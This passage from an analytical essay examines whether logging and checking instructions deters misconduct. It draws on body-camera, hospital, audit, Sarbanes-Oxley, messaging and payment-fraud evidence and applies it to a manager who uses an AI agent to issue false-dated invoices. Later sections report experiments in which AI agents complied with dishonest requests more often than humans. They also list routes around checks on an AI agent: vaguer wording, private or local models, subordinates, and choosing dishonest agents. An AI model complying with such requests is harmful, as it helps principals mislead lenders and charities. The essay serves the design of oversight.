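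| Per 1,000 officers per year | Officers without cameras | Estimated difference with cameras | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded uses of force | 807 | +74 | 87 |
| Civilian complaints | 280 | +57 | 41 |

Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. For uses of force, the 95% interval runs from about 95 fewer to 250 more, so the data rule out a fall of more than about 12%. Officers with cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for the others. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, the peer-reviewed version published in 2019, reached the same conclusion.

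Other trials have had different results. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review of 30 studies, found 16.6% fewer complaints on average when officers wore cameras, but the results for use of force varied widely. In Washington, a 16.6% fall would have meant about 46 fewer complaints per 1,000 officers, which is outside the range the Washington data support. The reviewers could not tell whether complaints fell because officers behaved better, citizens behaved better, or citizens became less inclined to complain.

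Yokum and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found no effect from the cameras. The department had spent years reforming its use of force under federal oversight, so perhaps little misconduct remained for a camera to prevent. Bystanders already filmed officers on their phones. Officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, which would hide some of the effect; about 70% of calls had at least one camera-wearing officer on the scene. Officers report their own uses of force, so a camera might have made them report a larger share of incidents. People may also stop noticing a camera, or may not think about it in a fight.

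The last reason applies less to the sales manager, who has all afternoon to consider his invoices. The others could easily apply to a company. If its finance department already checks every invoice, a log of instructions adds little.

The trial compared officers with and without cameras but did not vary how often supervisors watched the footage, so it cannot show whether cameras work better when officers expect someone to watch. It does show that a large department can record its officers in detail for months without a measurable change in their conduct.

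Who controls the recording may also matter. Yokum and colleagues mention a follow-up to earlier camera trials in Britain and the United States, which had uneven results. The follow-up found support for the idea that results varied because some officers had more freedom than others to decide when to record. In Washington, officers mostly recorded when the rules told them to. An instruction log that the manager can pause would be a weaker test of recording than the Washington cameras were.

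### Hospital staff who received an email

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested the effect of warning employees whose suspected misconduct had already been recorded. The study took place at a large academic medical center whose software flags staff who open the files of patients they are not treating. Between January and July 2018 it flagged 444 employees. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email on the night they were flagged, saying that the hospital had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

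| | Email the same night | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Broke the rule again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, when it disciplined everyone it had identified. The email therefore worked before anyone was punished, although the people who received it may well have expected punishment. Software identified these people, so nobody had to read every log entry.

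The effect is large enough to be somewhat suspicious. Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" although they describe random selection. Their methods section also mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to this trial and seems to come from another paper. Nick Culbertson, a coauthor, worked for Protenus, a company that sells patient-privacy monitoring to hospitals. These problems alone would not produce a gap of 2% against 40%, but the result needs independent replication.

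In the group that received no email, 313 of the 326 later violations involved the same patient as the employee's first. Most of these employees were therefore returning to one file, perhaps a relative's or a colleague's, and the email interrupted a habit. Some may also have thought that looking was harmless until the hospital told them otherwise, a mistake that a manager who puts false dates on invoices is less likely to make.

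The trial provides no evidence on preventing a first offence, because everyone in it had already committed one. If the sales manager's case went the same way, the early-dated invoices would go out in September, he would get a message that evening, and he would not try it again in December. That would still be a considerable gain for a company, because it would catch most schemes of this kind in their first quarter, before the sums grew.

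### Whether a reader explains the difference

The obvious hypothesis is that recording people changes their conduct when somebody reads the record and responds, and does little otherwise. The studies fit it unevenly:

| Setting | What was on record | Who responded | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| British audits | Signature on the report | More analysts followed the companies | Better on four measures |
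| Dutch audits | Signature on the report | Not measured | No substantial change |
| American audits, first year | Name in a separate form | Few investors | Mostly unchanged |
| Washington police | Video | Trial did not vary this | No detectable change |
| Hospital, no email | Access to files | Nobody until the trial ended | 40% reoffended |
| Hospital, email | Access to files | Hospital wrote the same night | 2% reoffended |

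Only the hospital study isolates the effect of a response, because both of its groups were equally on record. The American audits and the police cameras fit the hypothesis, but they fit equally well with the view that people who already work under heavy supervision have little room to improve. The Dutch result could count against the hypothesis if investors there read the signatures, but nobody seems to have checked. The evidence that a reader's response matters therefore comes mostly from one imperfect trial. It is also supported by the lack of any study here in which a record with no known reader clearly improved conduct.

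The calculation in the first section shows how much reading a company would need. If the manager has approved a prompt that names the false dates, his moral cost is $6,000 and attribution is 0.8. With $10,000 to gain and $100,000 to lose, the scheme stops paying once he puts the chance of discovery above

($10,000 − $6,000) ÷ (0.8 × $100,000) = 5%

If the log holds only "get this quarter's number up", his moral cost is $2,000 and attribution is 0.15, and the chance of discovery has to exceed

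($10,000 − $2,000) ÷ (0.15 × $100,000) = 53%

Having finance staff look closely at one in ten logged approvals would be enough in the first case but far from enough in the second. The effect depends on how likely the manager thinks a check is, which may be far from the true likelihood. A message about something he did last week would change his estimate more than a policy document promising regular audits.

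### Observers who can flag an instruction

These studies concern people who act for themselves. In one experiment, someone else reads the instructions that principals send to AI agents (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026, *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, accepted by *PNAS Nexus*). It again used a die-reporting game, but this time over-reporting could cost a charity money. The 600 principals told either a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy, and three language models served as the AI agents. Principals asked AI agents for more misconduct than human agents, and the AI agents complied more often, so delegation to AI harmed the charity more.

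Another 300 participants then acted as observers, who could pay their own money to flag a principal's instruction. A flag cancelled the principal's gain in favour of the charity. Observers flagged more often the more unethical the request was, and it made no difference whether the principal had sent it to a human or a machine. Because principals had sent worse requests to AI agents, requests to AI drew more flags, and the extra flags fully offset the additional harm of delegating to AI.

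The result is encouraging partly because flagging cost the observers money and many presumably could have kept quiet. It also suggests that delegating to a machine does not by itself shield a principal from blame. An earlier experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines*, points the other way. Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether another player's payment would depend on their own score or on that of an agent, either a human or an algorithm. Others could then punish or reward the participants. The paper's conclusion is in its subtitle, "Artificial Agents May Help to Evade Punishment". People in the earlier experiment judged a choice to delegate in light of how things turned out, while those in the later one judged what the principal had asked for. If that explains the different findings, a log of instructions gives observers a better basis for blame than a log of results.

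The design assumes that somebody sees the instruction. In a company, this requires a log and an observer who has permission to open it and does not share in the manager's bonus. A manager who runs his own agent on a private account has no observer.

It also assumes the observer can tell what the instruction means. These principals stated how strongly they preferred profit to accuracy in a game where profit came from false reports, so a strong preference for profit was close to a request to cheat. Ordinary language is harder to interpret, and raters and principals disagreed about how many of the plain-language instructions that Köbis and colleagues collected were dishonest. An observer who paid to flag "get this quarter's number up" after seeing only that instruction would usually be flagging an honest manager, so the observer also needs to see the manager's answer to a clarification request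 or a confirmation prompt.

Flags in the experiment also took effect at once and at a known price, whereas a bookkeeper who reports a sales manager may face a months-long investigation, a hostile boss and no result. Purcell and colleagues take their findings as support for protecting whistleblowers, which would make speaking up less risky. An office observer might also have hundreds of instructions to review, and the people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment show how badly attention can slip under that load.

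Flagging happens after the principal has made a request, so the offset measures how much harm observers repaired, not how many principals would have asked for less if they had expected an observer. In the first section's formula, a flag removes the gain *G*, so a principal who expected one might not bother to cheat. That prediction is plausible but needs its own test.

There appears to be no published experiment in which principals know beforehand that someone will read what they tell an AI agent. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared people who could tell whether they were dealing with a human or a language model with people who could not. When delegation was hidden, participants delegated 41% of their decisions, and payoffs were about the same as between people who knew they were dealing with a human. The experiment was about cooperation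 and fairness, and nobody read the delegators' instructions.

Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could tell half the principals in Purcell and colleagues' game, before they choose, that an observer will see the instruction and may cancel their gain. A company could also run its own version of the hospital trial. Its invoicing system could pick half the managers at random and, whenever one of their agents issues invoices dated before shipment, write to the manager that evening, with a copy to finance: "Your agent issued 14 invoices dated before the goods ship. Please send the customers' requests to hold the goods." By the end of the next quarter the company would know whether early invoicing was less common among those managers than among the rest.

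## Where misconduct moves when a check is added

Suppose the company sends those evening messages to a random half of its managers, and early-dated invoices become rarer in that half. The managers may have stopped misstating revenue, or they may have found a way to do it that triggers no message. The second outcome is displacement, in which misconduct moves to a channel, wording, agent or person that the check does not cover. A principal who wants deniability is especially likely to look for such a route, because he also wants to avoid blame.

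### Telling displacement from reduction

A company can express displacement as a rate:

displacement rate = rise in misconduct outside the check ÷ fall in misconduct the check covers

Suppose the number of false-dated batches that go through the company's agent falls from 40 a quarter to 10, while managers issue 15 more by other means. The displacement rate is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, and the total has fallen by 15 batches. At 100%, the check has moved the misconduct without reducing it, and above 100% it has increased the total. The rate can be negative if misconduct by other means also falls, because a manager who learns that someone is watching his agent may become more careful about everything else.

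The company usually sees the checked channel best, which makes it hard to measure how much misconduct moves elsewhere. Suppose auditors find 60% of the false batches that go through the company's agent and 10% of those that don't. If 30 false batches move away from the agent, the auditors will find 3 of them instead of 18, so detected misconduct will fall although the number of false batches hasn't changed.

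A randomised trial can mislead in a similar way. Suppose each half of the managers issued 20 false batches a quarter before the trial. If the managers who receive messages pass 10 of theirs to colleagues who don't, the counts become 10 and 30. Comparing the two halves suggests that the messages cut false batches by two-thirds, but the total is still 40. The company can reduce this problem by assigning whole offices to one group or the other, and by tracking the total as well as the difference between groups.

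It also helps to measure an effect that every method of misconduct produces. When managers pull revenue forward into September, October's revenue falls, so the company can look for a jump in the last week of one quarter and a slump in the next quarter, whoever issued the invoices. Carcello and Li's study of British audit signatures included such a measure. A company that switched from one method of inflating profit to another would still have met its earnings threshold, but fewer companies met one after the signature rule. The hospital trial by Jiang and colleagues had no such measure, so an employee who stopped opening a file and asked a colleague to look instead would have counted as a success.

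### A choice between two channels

The calculation in the first section gave the sales manager one way to issue false invoices. If he has several, he can work out his expected profit from each:

G − M − (p × a × F) − S

Here *S* is the cost of using that route, such as time and trouble, and the other letters mean the same as before. He picks the most profitable route and gives up only if every route would lose him money.

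Suppose his second route is an AI account he pays for himself. He exports the order book to it, has it prepare the invoices, and uploads them to the invoicing system. This takes an afternoon, which he values at $1,000. Assume discovery and attribution are as likely as they were with the company's agent before any check was added, because he can still say that the software chose the dates.

| Situation | Profit through the company's agent | Profit through the private account | What the manager does |
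|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $6,000 | $5,000 | Uses the company's agent |
| Logged confirmation prompt on the company's agent | −$20,000 | $5,000 | Uses the private account |
| Same prompt, and the invoicing system refuses uploads | −$20,000 | −$4,000 | Gives up |

In the last row he would have to enter the invoices by hand, which raises *S* to $10,000. In the middle row the company's log shows no false dates, but he has lost only $1,000. Doubling the penalty for misusing the company's agent would not change his behaviour, because he has already stopped using it. Once a check makes one route unprofitable, only the most profitable remaining route matters.

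Switching to the private route costs some managers more than others. If 100 managers are tempted, their switching costs are spread evenly from nothing to $12,000, and each switches only when the cost is under $6,000, then 50 will switch and 50 will give up. The displacement rate is 50%. If the company could add $3,000 to everyone's cost of using the private route, only 25 would switch.

The harm per act also matters. Each manager who switches sends the company's customer list to an outside provider. If that makes a false batch twice as harmful, the 50 batches that move do as much harm as the original 100.

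Switching to avoid a check may also make it harder for a manager to excuse himself. If he types "get this quarter's number up", he can tell himself that he only set a target. That is harder to believe once he has exported the order book to avoid a question, and an auditor who finds the export will probably doubt it too.

### Executives who certified their accounts

The United States adopted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Act made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. Like a confirmation prompt, certification requires a named person to approve particular figures. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) compares the use of two ways of inflating profit before and after the Act.

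The first way enlarges accruals through accounting choices, such as dating invoices early. The second, which researchers call real earnings management, changes the business itself. A company can offer discounts to bring sales forward, cut advertising and research, or make more goods than it needs so that the factory's fixed costs are spread over more units.

The data cover 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. Abnormal accruals grew until the scandals and then fell, ending up about 1.5% of company assets below where the trend would have put them. An index of real earnings management rose. The pattern also appears among companies that only just met a target, which are the likeliest to have manipulated their figures:

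| Companies that only just | Abnormal accruals, before and after the Act | Index of real earnings management, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided a loss | 7.3% of assets, then 5.2% | −0.114, then 0.010 |
| Matched or beat last year's profit | 4.8%, then 2.9% | −0.103, then 0.004 |
| Matched or beat analysts' forecasts | 3.2%, then 2.4% | −0.087, then −0.034 |

The executives with the most to gain, those holding many share options they could not yet exercise, also seem to have shifted towards real methods. Before the Act, they were heavy users of accruals. Afterwards, the link between holding such options and using accruals weakened. Cohen and colleagues suggest that real methods are harder to detect, because auditors and regulators are more likely to question an accounting choice than a pricing decision. Managers are also willing to use them. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal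 (2005), 80% of participants said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

The evidence does not establish a displacement rate. The two measures are in different units and cannot be added together, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether total earnings management changed. They also do not credit the Act alone, because the scandals had made investors, auditors and executives more careful. The index is crude because it adds up unusual cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, so cutting advertising lowers it even though such cuts are one of the methods in question. Its components are more informative. After the Act, unusual production costs rose and discretionary spending fell, as expected if companies were using real methods more.

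Later work weakens the case further. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on research design and that substitution between the two methods was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts the displacement account. It reports that both kinds fell soon after the new rules and that real earnings management stayed down, while accruals eventually returned to their old level. If so, the check's effect partly wore off, and a company that measured only the first year would overestimate it.

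Even if all the misconduct had moved, the move would have changed who was harmed. Sales that a company wins by discounting are real, so lenders who read its accounts are not misled about them. But the owners lose the margin, and Cohen and colleagues think real methods cost shareholders more than accruals do.

### Messages outside the record

American securities firms have long had to keep their business communications, but their staff then began discussing business on their own phones. In settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), firms admitted that employees had used iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal for business since at least 2019. The SEC said the firms had failed to preserve "the substantial majority" of these messages, according to Financial Advisor's *Wells Fargo, BNP to pay millions in fines in WhatsApp probes*.

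The SEC called the practice "pervasive and longstanding" in a statement that Insurance Journal (2024) quotes. Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications* notes that supervisors and senior managers also took part, so some of the people responsible for enforcing the rule were breaking it.

JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million in fines in late 2021, and total fines passed $3 billion within about two and a half years, according to American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more*. That total appears to include penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as well as the SEC, since Insurance Journal put the SEC's own fines at $1.7 billion in February 2024.

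These cases clearly show that business moved to unrecorded channels, but they are weaker evidence that misconduct did. The regulators punished firms for failing to keep and supervise messages, whatever they contained, and most of the messages were probably ordinary business on a convenient app. Nobody can check this, because many of them are gone. According to Finextra, the SEC complained that the missing records deprived it of evidence in its investigations.

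Convenience alone may start the same drift with AI agents. A manager who finds the company's agent slow might paste the order book into his own AI account for honest work. Once he does that every week, using the account for false dates takes no extra effort, and *S* in the earlier calculation falls to almost zero. A company can therefore limit displacement by making its logged agent at least as good as the private ones.

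Regulators also gave firms a reason to look for unrecorded messages themselves. In the August 2024 round, 26 firms paid $392.75 million, and the three that reported their own violations paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million, according to Seward & Kissel (2024). The other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million. The firms differed in size, so the gap overstates the discount for self-reporting.

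### Payments that the victim approves

European payment rules are the closest thing to a confirmation prompt in large-scale use. Since 2020 they have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so payers must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a phone. The code that approves a remote payment works only for the amount and payee that the payer specified, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop cannot use it to send himself €4,000.

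Card fraud rates are lower where authentication rules apply. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts the fraud rate on card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where authentication may not be required, at about 17 times the domestic rate. Foreign sellers may be riskier for other reasons, and the figures begin in 2022, after the rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the rules moved fraud abroad.

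Authentication is much less help when a fraudster persuades the victim to approve the payment. This is now the main kind of fraud on credit transfers, the ordinary bank payments that a customer sends to another account. It includes scams in which the fraudster poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank or a relative. Its share of fraudulent credit transfers by value rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Applied to the published totals, those shares give the following approximate amounts:

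| Fraudulent credit transfers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim tricked into paying | €1.3 billion | €1.85 billion |
| All other kinds | €0.7 billion | €0.65 billion |
| Total | €2.0 billion | €2.5 billion |

Fraud that relied on tricking the victim rose by roughly €550 million, while other kinds fell by about €50 million. Fraudsters switching methods between those two years can therefore account for only a small part of the rise, unless the other kinds would have grown had no one switched. Fraud across all payment types rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

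Authenticated credit transfers have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, but comparing the two directly is misleading. The EBA and ECB think the difference is probably due to banks applying authentication to larger and riskier payments.

The authentication rules seem to have made credit transfer fraud more laborious. Fraudsters have to deceive victims individually, which EBA and ECB suggest is one reason there were only 1.2 million fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 17 million fraudulent card payments. But the fraudulent transfers averaged €2,155 each, compared with €76 for the card payments. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, mainly because scams tricked them into paying (EBA, 2025), and 38% of the losses on card payments.

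The comparison with deniable delegation is imperfect, because the person approving the payment is the victim and the sales manager is the wrongdoer, but it fits better if he persuades someone else to approve. He might tell a finance clerk that a customer asked the company to hold the goods, and she might then approve the 14 invoices in her own name. The prompt would be accurate and the log complete, but both would make her look responsible.

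### Routes around a check on an AI agent

A principal can get around a check on an AI agent in at least four ways. Researchers have studied two of them directly, but the best evidence on the others is indirect.

| Route | Direct evidence | Nearest other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | People cheat more through vaguer interfaces, but did not delegate more often to get them | None needed |
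| Another agent or provider | Principals preferred dishonest agents | A theoretical model of agent choice |
| An unlogged or locally run model | None found | Unrecorded messages at financial firms |
| A subordinate who gives the instructions | None found | Human agents often refuse dishonest requests |

Vague interfaces did not attract extra users in the die-roll studies by Köbis and colleagues, but no participant could choose between a vague interface and an explicit one. Managers face that choice when a company adds questions to one agent and not to another. An experiment could offer people both a goal dial and a rule-writing form, then add a clarification request to the dial for half of them. Comparing the two groups' cheating across both interfaces would show how much cheating the request prevented and how much it moved to the form.

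Standing approvals are a related route, since a broad one granted in July removes the prompt in September without any change in wording.

A principal can download a model and run it on his own computer, where neither an employer nor a provider keeps a log. There appears to be no study of how often people run models locally to avoid a record. Local models are not necessarily more willing to cheat. Llama 3.3, the only openly released model that Köbis and colleagues tested, complied with fewer dishonest requests than the other three models. But a principal can keep trying models until one complies.

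A manager can also act through a subordinate, as managers did before computers. He tells a junior colleague to "sort out the quarter with the invoicing agent", she answers the agent's questions, and the log contains her name. But she may refuse, which on the first section's figures would cut his expected gain to $4,200, against costs of $4,000 before any check. If the chance that she would tell an auditor about his request raised the probability of attribution to him from 0.1 to 0.3, his costs would rise to $8,000 and the scheme would lose money.

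That estimate assumes she is as reluctant as someone who has to make the false report herself. She may feel less responsible if she only passes the instruction to an agent, as principals do. Nobody seems to have tested a chain of manager, subordinate and AI agent.

### Choosing an agent by its record

A principal can also avoid giving a dishonest instruction by choosing an agent that will cheat without one. In the supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw how human and machine agents had reported past die rolls and chose one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. The article's main text doesn't give the size of these preferences.

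Checks on instructions cannot catch misconduct that lies in the choice of agent. If the principal only asks for the rolls to be reported, the agent has nothing to clarify and the log contains an innocent request. To help, the log would also have to record which agents the principal could have used, what he knew about them, and who made the choice. That choice can matter a great deal, since models differed widely in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

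Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model randomly paired people who play the prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each player picks either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can also betray, and sees the other's choice before play begins. Some players are selfish, and the rest are willing to cooperate if they expect the other player to.

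In the paper's illustration, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual betrayal pays each 1, while betraying a cooperator pays 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Willing cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate. If 40% of players are willing cooperators, they would all betray without AI, because each would think the other side too likely to be selfish. When the moral AI is available, selfish players never adopt it, but 70% of willing cooperators do, and the other 30% respond by cooperating with the adopters.

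Selfish players can now exploit everyone who did, so they earn 2.12 on average and willing cooperators earn 1.31. The model assumes that the higher-earning type becomes more common over time, so willing cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the moral AI. Small flaws in the technology, such as a constraint that users can occasionally bypass, change where this process stops but do not prevent it.

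Ao and Wu find that if people may refuse to deal with users of the unconstrained AI, there is an outcome in which everyone adopts the moral AI and earns 3. Other outcomes in which selfish players do better remain possible, so the right to refuse does not guarantee that everyone adopts the moral AI.

This is a theoretical model of slow changes in a population, so it cannot predict how many managers will switch agents next quarter. The sales manager's situation also differs from the model in a way that makes the prediction worse. In the model, some people want the moral AI because it persuades others to cooperate with them. A scrupulous invoicing agent brings the manager no such benefit and costs him a bonus, and the lenders misled by a false invoice do not see which agent he chose. Someone would have to refuse on the lenders' behalf, such as an auditor who declines to rely on invoices from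 an agent that keeps no log.

### When moving is not worth the trouble

A check may displace little misconduct if people dislike cheating by the route that remains. In Studies 3 and 4 by Köbis and colleagues, participants did the task themselves and also delegated it to human and machine agents. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

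Suppose a check makes delegation slightly awkward, and 60 of 100 goal-setters decide to report their own die rolls. If they behave like the people who had no agent, about three of them will cheat. If the check doesn't affect the 40 who keep the dial, 34 of them will cheat. The total falls from 85 to 37 because those who stop delegating would have to misreport the rolls themselves, which is where people find it morally hardest to cheat. Köbis and colleagues similarly suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default. However, reporting ten die rolls takes a minute or two, and few managers would issue 200 invoices by hand.

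A company can also put the check in the invoicing system, where every false invoice ends up whether the company's agent, a private account or a junior colleague prepared it. If the system requires a customer's name for any invoice dated before shipment, and logs who supplied the name, switching agents no longer helps the manager. He can still look for an act that the rule does not cover.

He might have the agent offer 15% off to any customer who orders before the end of the month. The discount would cost the company $31,800 on $212,000 of orders and earn him his $10,000 bonus. Because the accounts would be accurate, the lenders would be better off than with false dates, but the owners might be worse off. A question about invoice dates cannot prevent this. The company would have to notice the discounts and change a bonus that rewards revenue regardless of cost.
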